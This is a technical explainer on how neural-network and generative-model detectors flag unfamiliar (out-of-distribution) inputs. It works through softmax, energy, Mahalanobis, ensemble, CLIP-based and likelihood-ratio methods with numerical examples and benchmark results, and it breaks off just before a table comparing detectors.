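Weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the analyst knows how the mix of inputs has changed. *ConfHit* (2026) cites versions of this method for single p-values and for multiple testing. Suppose night photographs made up 20% of the calibration set but 60% of later inputs. Each night photograph in the calibration set gets a weight of 3, and each day photograph gets a weight of 1/2. Weighting cannot correct for the jaguars, because the calibration set contains none.

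Xie and colleagues suggest combining their method with an outlier test. The combined system could use the joker for rare categories from the usual source and decline to answer when an input probably comes from a different source.

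## How do neural network classifiers score an input as unfamiliar?

A conformal outlier test limits false alarms with any familiarity score, but the score affects how many unfamiliar inputs the test catches. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, with low confidence marking an input as unfamiliar. In a widely used type of network, however, confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data, so the test can miss them.

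### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. As long as the same results stay negative, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights in that sum change when a different set of results turns negative, but the number of possible sets is finite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, the weights eventually stop changing, and each logit then changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows.

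Suppose that multiplying an input by t gives a leopard logit of 1 + 0.2t and a lion logit of 1 + 0.1t. The gap between them is 0.1t, so the softmax probability of "leopard" is 73% at t = 10, 99.3% at t = 50 and 99.995% at t = 100. Hein and colleagues show that confidence approaches 100% as t grows for almost every starting input, unless two classes have the same weights. If all the logits are divided by 10 before the softmax, t must be ten times larger to produce the same confidence.

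A radial basis function network scores each class by summing functions that each peak at a training example and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every class scores close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that, far enough from the data, this class dominates the original ones.

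The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up indefinitely. We also learn little from it about the jaguar, whose picture closely resembles the training pictures of leopards.

### A search for false signs of life

In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) looked for confident errors among a finite set of inputs for which they knew every correct answer. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, can take 5.4 trillion forms. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them can reproduce.

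Gupta and Adami trained a small network on 80% of these replicators and an equal number of randomly drawn non-replicators. It misclassified two of 7,236 held-out programs, half of each kind, for an accuracy of 99.97%. They then took a program, changed one instruction at a time, and kept a change only if it raised the network's confidence that the program could replicate. All 1,560 of these searches reached 100% confidence within about 150 queries, and none ended at a real replicator. Each query tested one proposed change, and the search discarded those that did not help, although Popular Science's *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life* describes this as 150 small changes to the code.

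Most of the final programs differed from the nearest real replicator in three or four of the nine instructions. The network had apparently learned roughly what replicators look like without learning which exact combinations work.

The held-out test had already shown a sign of the problem. The network made two errors, both false positives, among 3,618 non-replicators. If the same error rate held for all 5.4 trillion programs, the network would accept about 3 billion non-replicators, or about 83,000 for every real replicator. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rate like this looks negligible in a test with equal numbers of replicators and non-replicators.

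The searches show how the network behaves when someone looks for its mistakes, not when it receives inputs by chance. When Gupta and Adami accepted every random change instead, the highest confidence along the way averaged only 19% to 29%. Logistic regression and a small transformer were as easy to fool as the original network. Searches against a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached average confidences of only 41% and 75% from the two kinds of starting program, and some found real replicators.

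Gupta and Adami warn that classifiers on space missions could report life where there is none, but acknowledge that their experiment can only suggest this weakness in systems that analyse chemical samples. They call the misleading programs out-of-distribution, although the network had learned "non-replicator" as one of its two categories. Its 28,936 training examples of that category were too few to cover the region near the real replicators.

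### Scores from the logits

Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained network without retraining it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 of them and groups them by whether they use the logits, the features, both, or logits computed after altering the features or weights.

The oldest of the 21 uses the highest softmax probability as the familiarity score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it to detect both unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs that the network had misclassified. The score works well for inputs that leave the network undecided between classes. The paper warned that the probability is misleading when taken at face value, but a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues describe this score as highly competitive,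 despite their objections to the whole approach.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it so that unfamiliar inputs have high energy. It is easier to use with the sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar:

negative energy = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

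For the earlier logits of 5, 2 and 0, the negative energy is 5.05. Subtracting 4 from each logit lowers it to 1.05 but leaves the highest softmax probability at 94.7%. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one had nearly the same highest softmax probability (1.0 and 0.99), but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

The two scores are closely related, because the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the highest logit minus the negative energy. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting them removes some of the useful signal.

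Liu and colleagues argue that training gives familiar inputs low energy. However, the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them would leave it unchanged. Training often gives familiar inputs high logits overall, but the loss does not require this. Energy also has the far-away problem. In the ReLU example above, negative energy keeps rising with t and reaches about 21 at t = 100.

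### Scores from the features

A detector can instead measure how far an input's features lie from those of each known class. With μ for the average features of a class and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The detector calculates this distance for every class and takes the smallest value. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the method in a more elaborate form, which altered each input slightly and then combined distances from several layers. Later versions mostly use only the last features before the logits.

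In a simple example, a classifier trained only on leopards and zebras has three features. The leopard logit equals the first feature, the zebra logit equals the second, and neither uses the third, which measures how stocky the animal is. The features average (8, 2, 1) for leopards and (2, 8, 1) for zebras. Within each class, they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so D² is the ordinary squared distance.

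A photograph of a jaguar has the features (7, 1, 5). Its three scores are

highest softmax probability: exp(7) / (exp(7) + exp(1)) = 99.8%

negative energy: log(exp(7) + exp(1)) = 7.0

squared distance from the leopards: (7 − 8)² + (1 − 2)² + (5 − 1)² = 18

If each threshold accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors flag softmax probabilities below 97.5%, negative energies below 6.4 and squared Mahalanobis distances above 7.8. The softmax and energy detectors therefore accept the jaguar, while the Mahalanobis detector flags it. The results differ for two other unfamiliar animals.

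| Picture | Features | Highest softmax probability | Negative energy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | (7, 1, 5) | 99.8% | 7.0 | 18, flagged |
| Puma | (6, 1, 1) | 99.3% | 6.0, flagged | 5 |
| Genet | (7.5, 4.5, 1) | 95.3%, flagged | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Each detector flags one of the three animals and misses the other two. The jaguar is unusual only in a feature that does not affect the logits. The puma has no rosettes, so it gives weaker evidence for "leopard" but no more evidence for "zebra". The genet, a small African carnivore with a spotted coat and a ringed tail, gives some evidence for both classes.

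### When the length of the features misleads

The Mahalanobis distance works very well with some networks and poorly with others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The more accurate network classified 87.1% of images correctly but accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar pictures as familiar at the usual threshold. The other classified 84.5% correctly and accepted 31.3% of unfamiliar pictures.

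They trace the difference to the method's assumptions that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same spread. In the first network, the length of the feature vector varied far more than these assumptions allow, and pictures with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether or not they were. This also helps explain why the method often fails to flag plain black images, which a person would easily reject.

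To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the distributions. The average leopard in the example becomes (0.96, 0.24, 0.12) and the jaguar (0.81, 0.12, 0.58), so they remain far apart. The puma becomes (0.97, 0.16, 0.16), which is very close to the leopard. Normalising removes the weakness in the puma's features that the energy score detected. This makes a puma harder to recognise as unfamiliar, but it also makes a leopard in fog less likely to be mistaken for an unfamiliar animal.

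Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 networks. The 2018 idea still performs well in this form. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the normalised distance or a close variant was the best detector for six of eight networks, though often by a small margin. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution that covers all the training data. This resembles the Bayesian comparison between a known category and a wider base distribution, but it doesn't use the counts.

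Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from an input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, usually after normalising both. They make no assumption about the shape of a class, so they suit a class that forms several separate clusters, as the zebra pictures may. However, the detector must store the training features and search them for every new picture, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) consider a significant drawback in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

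### Combining features and logits

ViM, a hybrid detector, finds the directions in which the training features vary most. It then measures the length of the part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside those directions, multiplies it by a constant, and uses the result as the logit of an extra class. In the leopard and zebra example, the training features vary mainly in the first two dimensions, and the jaguar's third feature is 4 units from its usual value. If the constant is 2, the extra logit is 8, and a softmax over 7, 1 and 8 gives the extra class a probability of 73%. For a typical leopard, that probability would be less than 1%.

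Other detectors alter the features before calculating the energy. ReAct, for instance, caps unusually large feature values so that a few extreme ones from an unfamiliar image cannot produce a high logit by themselves.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) explain why logits miss some of the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. The network calculates a class's logit by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Small weights suppress features that don't help identify that class, even if those features would reveal an unfamiliar input. Their method compares both the original and the weighted features with their averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled top logit. For one ImageNet class, the average top logit was 8.96 for familiar pictures and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones that scored highest. The COSTARR scores were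 further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

PostMax divides an input's largest logit by the length of its feature vector. It had the highest AUROC in the African wildlife test by Huo and colleagues. The division helps if unfamiliar inputs have longer feature vectors than familiar ones, but Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that other studies found them to be shorter, in which case it would make detection worse.

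### OpenMax and the most extreme training examples

A detector has to judge whether an input lies farther from a class than the class's own members ever do, which depends much more on the most distant members than on the average one. Extreme value theory describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these extremes approaches one of a few standard forms, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution.

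OpenMax was the first widely used method to apply this idea to deep networks. It averages the activations for each class and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances between that average and the class's training examples. It uses this distribution to convert a new input's distance from the average into a probability that the input lies outside the class, then moves that share of the class's logit to an extra "unknown" class.

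Suppose the jaguar gets logits of 5 for leopard, 2 for lion and 0 for zebra, and has a 0.8 probability of lying beyond the leopard class. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, it lowers the leopard logit from 5 to 1 and gives "unknown" a logit of 4. The softmax then assigns 83% to "unknown", 11% to lion, 4% to leopard and 2% to zebra.

OpenMax lets a classifier explicitly answer "none of these". But Rabinowitz and colleagues report that OpenMax and a later method, also based on extreme value theory, performed little better than a good closed-set classifier. PostMax still uses this theory, but OpenMax is now mainly of historical interest.

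### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble consists of several networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. If the training data don't settle how to classify an input, the networks may give different answers. We can measure this disagreement as

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two classes, it runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a 50–50 split.

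Suppose three of five networks give the jaguar a 95% probability of being a leopard, and the other two give it a 95% probability of being a lion. The average is 59% leopard, with an entropy of 0.98 bits. Each network's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.69 bits. If all five had given 59% leopard, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. A blurred picture of a known animal could produce that pattern, and more training would not make the picture clearer.

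Ensembles can also reduce overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Each ReLU network may become certain, but if the networks become certain of different classes, their average stays uncertain. All five could still agree on "leopard" if they had all learned to look for rosettes. Hein and colleagues cite a medical study in which ensembles and similar techniques did not work for OOD detection, though they help adjust confidence on familiar inputs.

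Running five networks also takes five times the computation. An approximation called dropout, which needs less computation, makes repeated predictions with one network, switching off a different random set of its units each time.

### Training on sample outliers

If people know roughly what unfamiliar inputs will look like, they can include examples in training. The total loss is then

classification loss on familiar inputs + λ × penalty for confidence on outliers

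where λ sets the importance of the penalty. With ten classes, the penalty is lowest when the network gives an outlier a probability of 10% for each class.

Hein and colleagues trained a network to give low confidence to outliers made from smoothed random noise and scrambled training pictures. Its confidence stayed high on slightly altered versions, so they searched the altered versions of each outlier for the one with the highest confidence and trained on that. This also lowered confidence on several unrelated collections of real pictures.

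Outlier exposure, developed around the same time, uses real pictures from other datasets instead of noise. Liu and colleagues combined it with energy, using a loss that penalises familiar pictures whose negative energy is below one margin and outliers whose negative energy is above a lower one. With margins of 20 and 5, for example, a familiar picture with a negative energy of 17 would add (20 − 17)² = 9 to the loss, and an outlier with a negative energy of 7 would add (7 − 5)² = 4.

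They took outliers from a collection of 80 million web pictures, after removing those that also appeared in the familiar dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using these outliers reduced the average FPR@95 from 33% to 3%, with similar classification accuracy. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, sets the margins from the energies of separate familiar and unfamiliar pictures, so it needs additional unfamiliar examples.

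The benefit depends on how well the outliers represent later inputs. Pictures of cats from other continents would probably help the African classifier recognize jaguars as unfamiliar more than street scenes or noise would. But if someone can collect pictures of jaguars, they could also add "jaguar" as a class.

### Comparing an image with words

Image-text models such as CLIP turn pictures and words into vectors in a shared space. To classify a picture, the model measures how similar the picture's vector is to the vector of each class name. A detector called MCM applies softmax to these similarities and uses the highest probability as the familiarity score. It needs only a list of class names from the user, with no training pictures.

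Rozumnyi and colleagues divide each similarity by 0.01 before taking exponentials. If a jaguar picture has similarities of 0.30 with "leopard", 0.24 with "lion" and 0.20 with "zebra", the exponentials are exp(30), exp(24) and exp(20). The MCM score is then 99.7%, so MCM has the same weakness as softmax in an ordinary classifier.

NegLabel adds a second list of words that are not among the known classes. Its score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

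sum over known names / (sum over known names + sum over other words)

Adding "jaguar", which has a similarity of 0.31, to the second list reduces the score to 27%. Adding 1,000 words like "teapot" instead, each with a similarity of 0.15, would reduce it only to 99.97%.

NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, choosing those least similar to the known class names. This avoids rejecting real leopards for matching words that describe them well, but it may also exclude "jaguar", the word that would help most here. EOE instead uses a large language model to suggest categories that people might confuse with the known ones, and a list for African mammals could well include jaguars.

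Both methods depend on the image-text model having learned what the words mean. They work well for animals that have names but are missing from the user's list. An undescribed species has no name to add, although its image may still match another added word better than any known class.

### What recent detectors need

Some recent work tries to reduce the amount of data a detector must store. Pasarkar and Dieng score an input by how much it would increase the diversity of a class's features. Their diversity measure can be read as the effective number of different items. Ten pictures with identical features have a diversity of 1. If one of the ten is completely different, with features at right angles to those of the others, the diversity is 1.22.

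Pasarkar and Dieng's detector calculates this increase for the most probable classes and weights it by the classifier's predictions. In some settings it also subtracts the increase for the whole dataset. The detector needs labelled training features, but they report that a random 1% of the training data gave similar performance. The amount of computation grows more slowly with the number of features than it does for the Mahalanobis distance.

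Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, detect unfamiliar inputs without labels. They use large networks that other researchers have trained on broad collections of data, and leave the weights unchanged. This addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers, whose features need only separate the classes they were trained on. A network trained on many kinds of pictures may have features that distinguish jaguars from leopards even if the user's data contain only leopards.

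Barkley and colleagues compare two detectors that need only unlabelled familiar inputs. The simpler one fits a single normal distribution to the features of all these inputs and measures a new input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. It then calculates the ratio between the steepness and curvature of the estimated log-density at a new input's features. Familiar inputs tend to have similar ratios, so the detector flags inputs whose ratios differ from theirs.

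They tested the detectors on DINOv3, a family of image networks trained without labels, in three sizes. The first test in the table uses CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes, as unfamiliar data. The second uses 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and averages the results for two sets of similar-looking unfamiliar pictures.

| DINOv3 size | CIFAR test, Mahalanobis | CIFAR test, ReSCOPED | ImageNet test, Mahalanobis | ImageNet test, ReSCOPED |
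|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 86.4% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Base | 92.3% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Large | 97.0% | 96.9% | 88.7% | 88.2% |

These AUROC values rise with network size, and in the harder test the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 9.3 points to 0.5. Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3, a family of language models. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve. They compared only two detectors, so this may not hold for others, and they note that it also needs testing on harder shifts.

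The method needs no labels, but it relies on DINOv3, whose training collection of about 1.7 billion pictures may include many of the categories that the tests count as unfamiliar. This overlap isn't a problem for someone who wants to find jaguars among African wildlife pictures, but the high scores may not carry over to objects that are also missing from DINOv3's training collection.

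## Why can a generative model find unfamiliar inputs more probable than familiar ones?

A generative model learns a probability density over whole inputs, whereas a classifier learns only what separates the known classes. The density the model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting such a model to the training data and refusing to classify any input whose likelihood is too low. This method needs neither labels nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

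### What the 2018 experiments found

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on three kinds of model. Glow, a normalising flow, turns a picture into noise through reversible steps and calculates the picture's density from the noise and how much the steps stretch or squeeze space. PixelCNN predicts each colour value from the earlier ones. A variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. After training on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, all three assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10.

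The table gives average results for Glow in bits per colour value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training set | Familiar test pictures | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per picture, or a factor of about 2^3,300 in likelihood. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of pictures they were trained on. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 pictures lower likelihoods than house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods from five separately trained models made almost no difference.

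Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently found the same thing in *WAIC, but Why?*. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 7.5% when its likelihoods were used to detect images of house numbers, where chance is 50%. Reversing the rule, so that high likelihood marks an input as unfamiliar, would raise this to 92.5%, but it would lower the AUROC for small ImageNet pictures from 93.8% to 6.2%.

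### The most probable input is not a typical one

One cause appears even in a normal distribution over 784 independent values (the number of pixels in a small greyscale image), each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density at a distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. But each value adds 1 to r² on average, so a random draw has an r² of about 784 and lies about √784 = 28 from the centre. About 95% of draws lie between 26.6 and 29.4 from it.

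Draws rarely land near the centre because there is so little volume there. A thin shell at distance 14 has about 10¹²⁸ times the density of one at distance 28, but 10²³⁶ times less volume. In d dimensions, almost all draws lie near distance √d. These draws belong to the typical set, the inputs whose log-density is close to the distribution's average.

A second source has the same centre, but its values vary only 80% as much. Its draws lie about 22.4 from the centre, so practically all of them have a higher density under the first distribution than its own draws.

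Nalisnick and colleagues found this pattern in the photographs. House numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 pictures, but the variance of those values is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the channel. The researchers showed, using an approximation, that one simplified type of flow would give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 pictures whatever its parameters. Greying a picture, which moves its colours towards the middle of the range, also raised its likelihood.

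### Smooth pictures are easy to predict

PixelCNN can predict a clear sky well even if it has never seen that sky, because each colour value is nearly the same as its neighbours. Suppose the model gives the correct value a probability of 1/2 in sky and 1/16 in foliage. A picture of 3,072 values then takes 3,072 bits to encode if it is all sky and 12,288 if it is all leaves. A model trained on forest pictures could therefore give an aeroplane in a clear sky a far higher likelihood than a leopard in a thicket.

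In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the failures to this excessive influence of complexity. In the most extreme case, pictures of a single colour needed only 0.59 bits per colour value under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than either the training pictures or the house numbers.

### Density depends on the coordinates

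Better training would not remove every difficulty. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out that even if a model learned the true density exactly, that density would still depend on how the inputs are represented. If z is a new way of expressing x, the density of z is the density of x divided by |dz/dx|, the factor by which the change stretches the scale at that point.

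For example, suppose brightness x ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so bright inputs are more common. We could record x² or x³ instead and still recover x.

| Brightness x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.83 |

The dark input is less probable than the other on the first scale, equally probable on the second and more probable on the third. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any distribution with a positive density everywhere, a reversible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs. Typicality tests have the same weakness, because on the x² scale every input has the same density and therefore counts as typical.

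They also built a picture from random pixels. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density test flags only the dark grey ones. The black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as many shades as the white ones, so both have about the same density.

The argument applies to continuous densities. PixelCNN can assign probabilities to discrete pixel values, and those probabilities do not change in this way, though someone still has to choose how finely to divide the colours.

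### Is the model wrong, or the rule?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to flaws in the models. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples. If that distribution never produces house numbers, its true density on them is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. The density would remain zero under any change of coordinates.

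A generative model can greatly overestimate the probability of unfamiliar pictures, such as house numbers, even if it never seems to generate them. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally probable familiar pictures and only 100 unfamiliar ones. If a model wrongly moves 0.02% of the total probability to the unfamiliar pictures, each of them gets a probability of two in a million, twice that of a familiar picture. Yet only one in 5,000 generated pictures would be unfamiliar, and the average log-likelihood of familiar pictures would fall by just 0.0002, so the usual tests of a generative model would miss the error. House numbers may be such a case, since they are smooth pictures and there are far fewer of those than textured ones.

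A model can also assign higher probability to unfamiliar inputs when the data has few dimensions. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a single bell curve to data poorly suited to one, and the curve peaks at a value highly atypical of the data.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence is all heads, but it lies outside the typical set, which contains sequences with about 75 heads. If we replace one of those sequences with all heads, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. This makes it hard to justify treating all heads as an anomaly but not the sequence it replaced.

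*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) introduces a generalised typicality test that works well on the standard comparisons, and concludes that the failure of plain likelihood is not clear evidence of a faulty model. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may succeed because they compensate for the model's errors. Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption of zero density, because even slight random noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere.

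Zhang and colleagues seem to have the better case for house numbers. With slight noise, the true density of a house number would no longer be zero, but it would still be tiny in ordinary pixel coordinates. Their diagnosis is little help in choosing a detector, however, because the model has to be accurate where it has no data. A perfect model of the African reserve would give the rare aardvark a low density and the jaguar a density of zero. If a real model is trained on pictures of neither animal, its training data provide no basis for giving them different densities.

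### How the remedies work

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For M inputs, it calculates

| average of −log p(x) over the M inputs − average of −log p(x) over the training data |

and compares the result with values from held-out familiar data. The Glow model used 3.39 bits per colour value on its CIFAR-10 training pictures, so the house numbers differ by 1.00 and the CIFAR-10 test pictures by only 0.08. Larger batches make such differences easier to see, because variation between single pictures averages out. The test detected several of the difficult datasets, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. It also misses unfamiliar inputs that happen to have ordinary likelihoods.

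Choi and colleagues instead trained five models and scored each input by the average of its log-likelihoods minus their variance. This score, called WAIC, penalises inputs on which the models disagree. They compared it with a typicality test, which measures how far the noise vector Glow computes for an input lies from the expected shell. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Likelihood | Distance from shell | WAIC |
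|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.5% | 74.4% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 75.6% | 22.9% | 99.7% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 93.8% | 12.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 50.6% | 44.0% | 50.4% |

The distance test did badly partly because the model did not put its training data on the expected shell. WAIC worked very well on the first three sets, but Choi and colleagues could not fully explain why, since WAIC is also highest at the centre of a simple normal distribution. None of the three scores could detect pictures that had only been turned upside down.

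Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second one that describes what many pictures have in common. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains this background model on randomly altered copies of the familiar data, which keep general statistics but lose much of the meaningful content. The score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose an image of a leopard in leaves takes 9,000 bits to encode under the main model and 9,600 under the background model, while an aeroplane in a clear sky takes 3,000 and 2,900. The aeroplane has the higher likelihood under the main model, but the log-likelihood ratio is +600 bits for the leopard and −100 for the aeroplane. On DNA sequences, the ratio depended much less than plain likelihood on the share of G and C. It raised the AUROC to 75.5%, which still leaves many errors, and worked better on genetically more distant classes.

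Serrà and colleagues make a similar correction, but they use the size of the compressed image file instead of the background model's bits. They report that their method performs comparably to or better than existing ones, with no settings to tune.

A ratio also solves the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same amount. But the user has to guess what unfamiliar inputs look like. Using likelihood alone also involves a guess, that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, and what counts as "evenly" again depends on the coordinates. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible score when this guess is correct. To test whether likelihood fails in practice only because most models work with pixels, they trained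 a density model on a network's features instead.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. A detector can add noise to an input, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. If the model was trained only on African mammals, it should restore a picture of a tapir badly.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction depends on how the difference between an input and its reconstruction is measured. When Choi and colleagues' autoencoder, trained on clothing, reconstructed handwritten digits, the results were barely recognisable, yet the pixel errors were about as large as those for clothing. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used generative reconstruction to locate the anomalies that had made a liver-segmentation model fail, and found that a different measure worked better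 than mean squared error on abdominal scans. Unlike a single familiarity score, this method shows a doctor where to look.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that all earlier diffusion detectors relied on reconstruction. It tested likelihood instead, found that it depended strongly on input complexity, as in older models, and corrected for this with another ratio. The results were comparable to those of the best generative detectors of the time.

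### Better density models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues argue that generative models, like classifiers, estimate the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a generative model estimates only the denominator.

In one example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The correct model of the familiar data is centred on 0, and its likelihood gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model centred on −10 gives 92%, because it ranks inputs by how far to the left they are, which is the best way to separate these two distributions.

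Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect with images. They treated one Glow model as the true source and trained a second, less accurate one on its output. The second model detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 98% against the first model's 96%. They consider this result absurd and attribute it to the assumption that the source could produce such faces at all, whereas Li and colleagues treat the conflict between accuracy and detection as general.

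Li and colleagues also fitted normal distributions to the ImageNet features of a classifier. Detection steadily improved as they made the fit worse by gradually replacing the measured covariances with a trivial one. Modelling features instead of pixels therefore does not remove the conflict between fit and detection. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A Diffusion Transformer, a much more modern model, also failed to detect unfamiliar data when they used its training loss as the score.

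### Recent detectors

Newer methods use more than the likelihood. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a flow to turn each input into noise and test whether the result looks like draws from a normal distribution. A list of 784 numbers, half +1 and half −1, lies exactly 28 from the centre, so it passes the distance test even though it clearly doesn't look like such draws. Bomatter and colleagues report strict control of false alarms and no bias towards simple pictures, without using any unfamiliar data.

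The older scores are still in use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests detectors on recordings of brain activity. The detectors include plain likelihood, typicality and a method that checks for unusual combinations of a flow's statistics.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most remedies for still reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every part of a layered model and compares batches of inputs. This could reveal that a camera has been moved to Brazil, but it would not flag a single image of a jaguar as unfamiliar.

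## How well do detectors do on careful benchmarks?

Detectors can look almost perfect on older tests with small pictures. Barkley and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 99.1% with their largest network over six pairs of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In their harder ImageNet test, the same detector reached only 86.5% on SSB-hard and 90.8% on NINCO, the two sets of unfamiliar pictures.

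### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark consists of a set of known classes, one or more sets of unfamiliar pictures, and a metric such as AUROC or FPR@95. Researchers usually take a whole dataset as the familiar data and choose other datasets that share none of its categories, according to *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared test platform for 35 methods. For large photographs, the familiar data are usually ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation pictures.

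*OpenOOD* also separates near datasets, which differ from the familiar data only in their categories, from far ones, which also differ obviously in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) applies this split on a larger scale. Its near sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (patterned surfaces) and OpenImage-O (mixed photographs).

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) ran 11 detectors on these sets with 11 ImageNet networks. The table gives averages over the networks for five of the detectors. VarRatio, their own score, is the distance to the nearest class divided by the variance of the distances to all classes.

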